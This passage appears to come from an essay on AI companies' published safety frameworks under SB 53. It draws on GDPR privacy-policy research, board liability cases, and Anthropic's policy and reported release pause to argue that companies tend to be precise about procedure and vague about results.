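Some laws now require a framework, so companies can no longer stay silent, but SB 53 leaves a company free to write a vague one. European privacy law suggests what might happen. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared thousands of privacy policies from before and after the European Union's data-protection law took effect. The policies grew much longer and on average became more specific, but many covered more subjects while becoming less specific about them. This happened even though the European law gives regulators much more power over what companies must disclose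 than SB 53 does.

Another reply is that specific promises are good for business. SolarWinds wrote its Security Statement for customers, and businesses that buy AI may want similar assurances. Anthropic's critics likewise complain that its old promise helped it recruit. But customers care most about risks to themselves, and few will pay extra for a promise about how a company trains unreleased models, which is where the pause commitment mattered.

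Directors also have their own reason to want definite rules. Boeing's board won its second case because it could show regular safety meetings and a record of managers working on specific problems. A board that has promised only to take safety seriously has no clear standard to measure managers against, and less to show a judge when something goes wrong. However, a strict internal policy would give directors much the same record as a published one, without exposing the company to accusations that it broke a public promise.

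These incentives probably push companies to be precise about procedure and vague about results. A company can nearly always deliver a report to its board on time, and doing so helps the directors in court. It can't be sure that it could stop a government from stealing its models, or pause while its competitors continue. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes firm promises about reports and approvals and softer ones about safeguards, but Anthropic's stated reasons would also produce this pattern.

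A company may also do more than it has promised. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had halted the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's steps voluntary. The directors can probably end the pause whenever they think it right, and a shareholder who disagreed could not point to a broken promise. But if Anthropic resumed general releases while still telling the public they were paused, it would be making a false statement of fact.
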